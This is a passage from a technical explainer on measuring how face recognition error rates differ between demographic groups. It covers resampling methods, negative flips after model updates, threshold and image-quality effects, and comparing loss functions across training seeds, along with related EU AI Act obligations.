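These calculations assume independent pairs, which real tests rarely have. Independent pairs use each person only once, so 300,000 pairs need 600,000 people. A tester can get about as many pairs by comparing 775 people with each other, but each person then appears in 774 pairs. In the Cognitec test, this kind of overlap roughly doubled the standard error for Black women.

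The remedy is to resample people instead of pairs:

1. Within each group, draw people at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original group.
2. Collect all the comparisons among the people drawn, and leave out those between two copies of the same person.
3. Find both models' thresholds again and recalculate every rate and measure.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The spread of the results gives the uncertainty.

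Leaving out pairs that compare a person with their own copy is essential. In a group of 2,600 people, these make up about 1 in 2,600 resampled pairs. Counted as false matches, they would outnumber the real ones by more than ten to one at an FMR of 0.00003. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Similarity Scoring*, Conti and Clémençon prove that naive resampling can misjudge the uncertainty of face recognition error rates, and they correct for this by recentring the resampled values.

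When a group has no errors, resampling can't show how uncertain its error rate is, because every resample has no errors either. The 3/n upper bound on that rate is also too low when the same person appears in more than one pair. The only real solution is to test more people from that group.

#### Following the same pairs through the update

Testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise. Group C's false matches rose from 100 to 120, an increase of only 1.3 standard errors if the two results are independent. But if both models falsely matched the same 70 pairs, the update fixed 30 false matches and created 50 new ones, and the difference of 20 is 2.2 standard errors.

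The 50 new errors are worth examining separately. In their 2021 paper *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues used the term "negative flips" for examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They found that updating an image classifier can produce many negative flips even when accuracy rises. Even if a new face recognition system is better on average, it is worse for someone it stops at a gate that the old system let them through every week.

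People also learn where a system tends to fail. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that a more accurate model can make a human-machine team perform worse if its errors no longer fall where the human expects them. A police operator who has learned to distrust one kind of match could miss a new model's errors for the same reason. Counting negative flips separately for each group would show which groups the new errors affect.

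### Other thresholds and poorer images

A result at one threshold may not hold at another. In *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics*, Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2021) compared two models that they describe as differing only in their loss, using 3.3 million images labeled for 47 attributes, including gender, age, hairstyle and accessories. With FaceNet, trained with a triplet loss, the differences in error associated with an attribute stayed fairly constant across thresholds. With ArcFace, trained with a margin loss, they often depended on the threshold. A developer who switches from a triplet loss to a margin loss therefore can't assume that measuring these differences at one threshold is still enough.

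Whether women or men have more false matches can depend on the threshold. Suppose that similarity scores follow a normal curve, with pairs of different women averaging 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and pairs of different men averaging 0 with a standard deviation of 0.08. At a threshold of 0.12, the false match rate (FMR) is 9.1% for women and 6.7% for men. The rates are equal at 0.16, and at 0.24 men's FMR is about three times women's. The difference in averages matters more at low thresholds and the difference in spread matters more at high ones, and a new loss can change both.

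In the Cognitec test, the algorithm missed White women slightly more often than White men at a threshold of 0.80 (1.4% against 1.2%), but missed the men more often at 0.90 (9.5% against 7.9%). Each group had fewer than 90 volunteers, so the reversal may be due to chance.

Changing the threshold can change the size of a difference between groups without reversing it. For FaceLLM-8B on IJB-C, the FMR ratio between women and men was 1.02 at the threshold where the overall error rates were equal, and 2.1 at an overall FMR of 0.1%. The second figure is based on only a handful of false matches, so it justifies further testing but doesn't establish a difference. A sensible test covers thresholds from the most lenient to the strictest that an operator might use, since operators do change their settings, as British police did in 2024.

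The test should also cover a range of image quality, with the operating threshold held fixed, because an operator doesn't reset it whenever a blurred picture arrives. The tester can degrade the same photographs in steps and measure each group's errors again with both models. This shows whether the model trained with the new loss makes more errors than the old one on one group's poor images. It can't reproduce differences in how the images were captured, such as cameras that underexpose dark skin, so the tester also needs real pictures from the place where the system will run.

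ISO/IEC describe this as a balance between two kinds of validity. In a controlled test on fixed images, testers can attribute a difference to a particular factor. A test of a system in use is closer to reality but includes uncontrolled influences. Testers must report any differences between their test conditions and the intended use.

### When the claim is about the loss

Showing that a loss function shifts errors requires retraining, with the same network, training images, optimiser and schedule for both versions, so that only the loss differs. An operator who is just choosing between two finished models doesn't need this test, because they don't need to know why the models differ.

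Comparing the models requires several training runs of each, with different random seeds. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained models several times, changing only the random seed. The models did almost equally well on ordinary test data but differed on more specific tests. For example, the accuracy of a skin condition classifier on particular skin types varied between seeds. The large variation between seeds in some of Dooley and colleagues' architectures suggests that the same can happen in face recognition.

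Resampling people doesn't capture the variation between training seeds, because it treats the trained model as fixed. The tester has to train models with several seeds for each loss and compare the difference between losses with the difference between seeds. If the error ratio varies by about 20% from seed to seed, five runs of each loss can reliably detect only a change of about a third or more. That isn't sensitive enough for most of the small ratio changes in the RFW experiments, where ArcFace and softmax often differed by less than 15%.

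The comparison also has to use the seeds the tester planned. A developer who trains ten models with the new loss, releases the fairest and compares it with a single run of the old loss will find an improvement even if the two losses are equivalent. An operator may still benefit, since choosing the fairest of several equally accurate models is a simple way to reduce differences between groups, provided that the chosen model still looks fairest when tested on new people.

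The tester should tune each loss separately, because margins and scale factors that suit ArcFace may not suit another loss. Comparing losses at one setting can make a poorly tuned loss look like a poor one. The tester can tune both models to the same overall accuracy on separate data before looking at any group's errors. Comparing models of equal accuracy also answers the objection that a gap between groups shrank only because all errors did.

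### What the EU AI Act requires

Annex III of the European Union's 2024 AI Act classes remote biometric identification, including searching recorded images for a person, as high-risk. It excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, as at a passport gate. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems because standards and national authorities weren't ready.

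Providers of high-risk systems will have to use training, validation and testing data that meet the Act's quality criteria. They will also need practices to detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The rules set no maximum error ratio and prescribe no summary measure. They also mainly concern data, so they are poorly suited to a change of loss function. A provider that retrains on the same images with a new loss could examine its training set, find nothing new and miss a shift that only comparing error rates between groups would reveal.

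Such a comparison needs labels for ethnic origin, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. A new Article 4a lets providers process them for bias detection under strict conditions. The European Union intends this permission to apply before the high-risk duties, so that providers can prepare. Three of the conditions affect the design of a test:

- Other data, including synthetic data, must be unable to do the job. Geradts's results support the case for real photographs, since the differences between groups shrank sharply when a second image generator produced the faces.
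- The provider must not pass the data to other parties, which could make it harder to commission an outside laboratory.
- The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A provider that deletes its labelled test set can't run the same test on the next version.

Police forces and other organisations that use a high-risk system may now process these data under the same conditions, but Article 4a doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

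For a model already on the market, it matters whether a new loss counts as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after any such modification, even if the system stays with its current user. Under *Recital 128*, a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, makes a system count as new. Neither mentions loss functions, but there is a good argument that retraining with a different loss qualifies, because it changes every embedding, invalidates the threshold and can redistribute errors. A provider could reply that a before-and-after test found no group worse off, and the quality of that test would then matter legally as well as technically. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification.

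If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment are treated separately. A one-off switch to a new loss function would not normally be such a change.

If a provider lawfully puts at least one unit of a system on the market before the duties begin, it can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting them. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly after that date, so replacing the loss function in 2028 could bring an old product under the full rules.

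Many providers build on a model that another company trained, and only that company knows which loss it used. The amended Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. This duty doesn't cover components released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. So a provider that builds on a freely licensed face recognition model has to test for itself how a new version changes the errors for each group.
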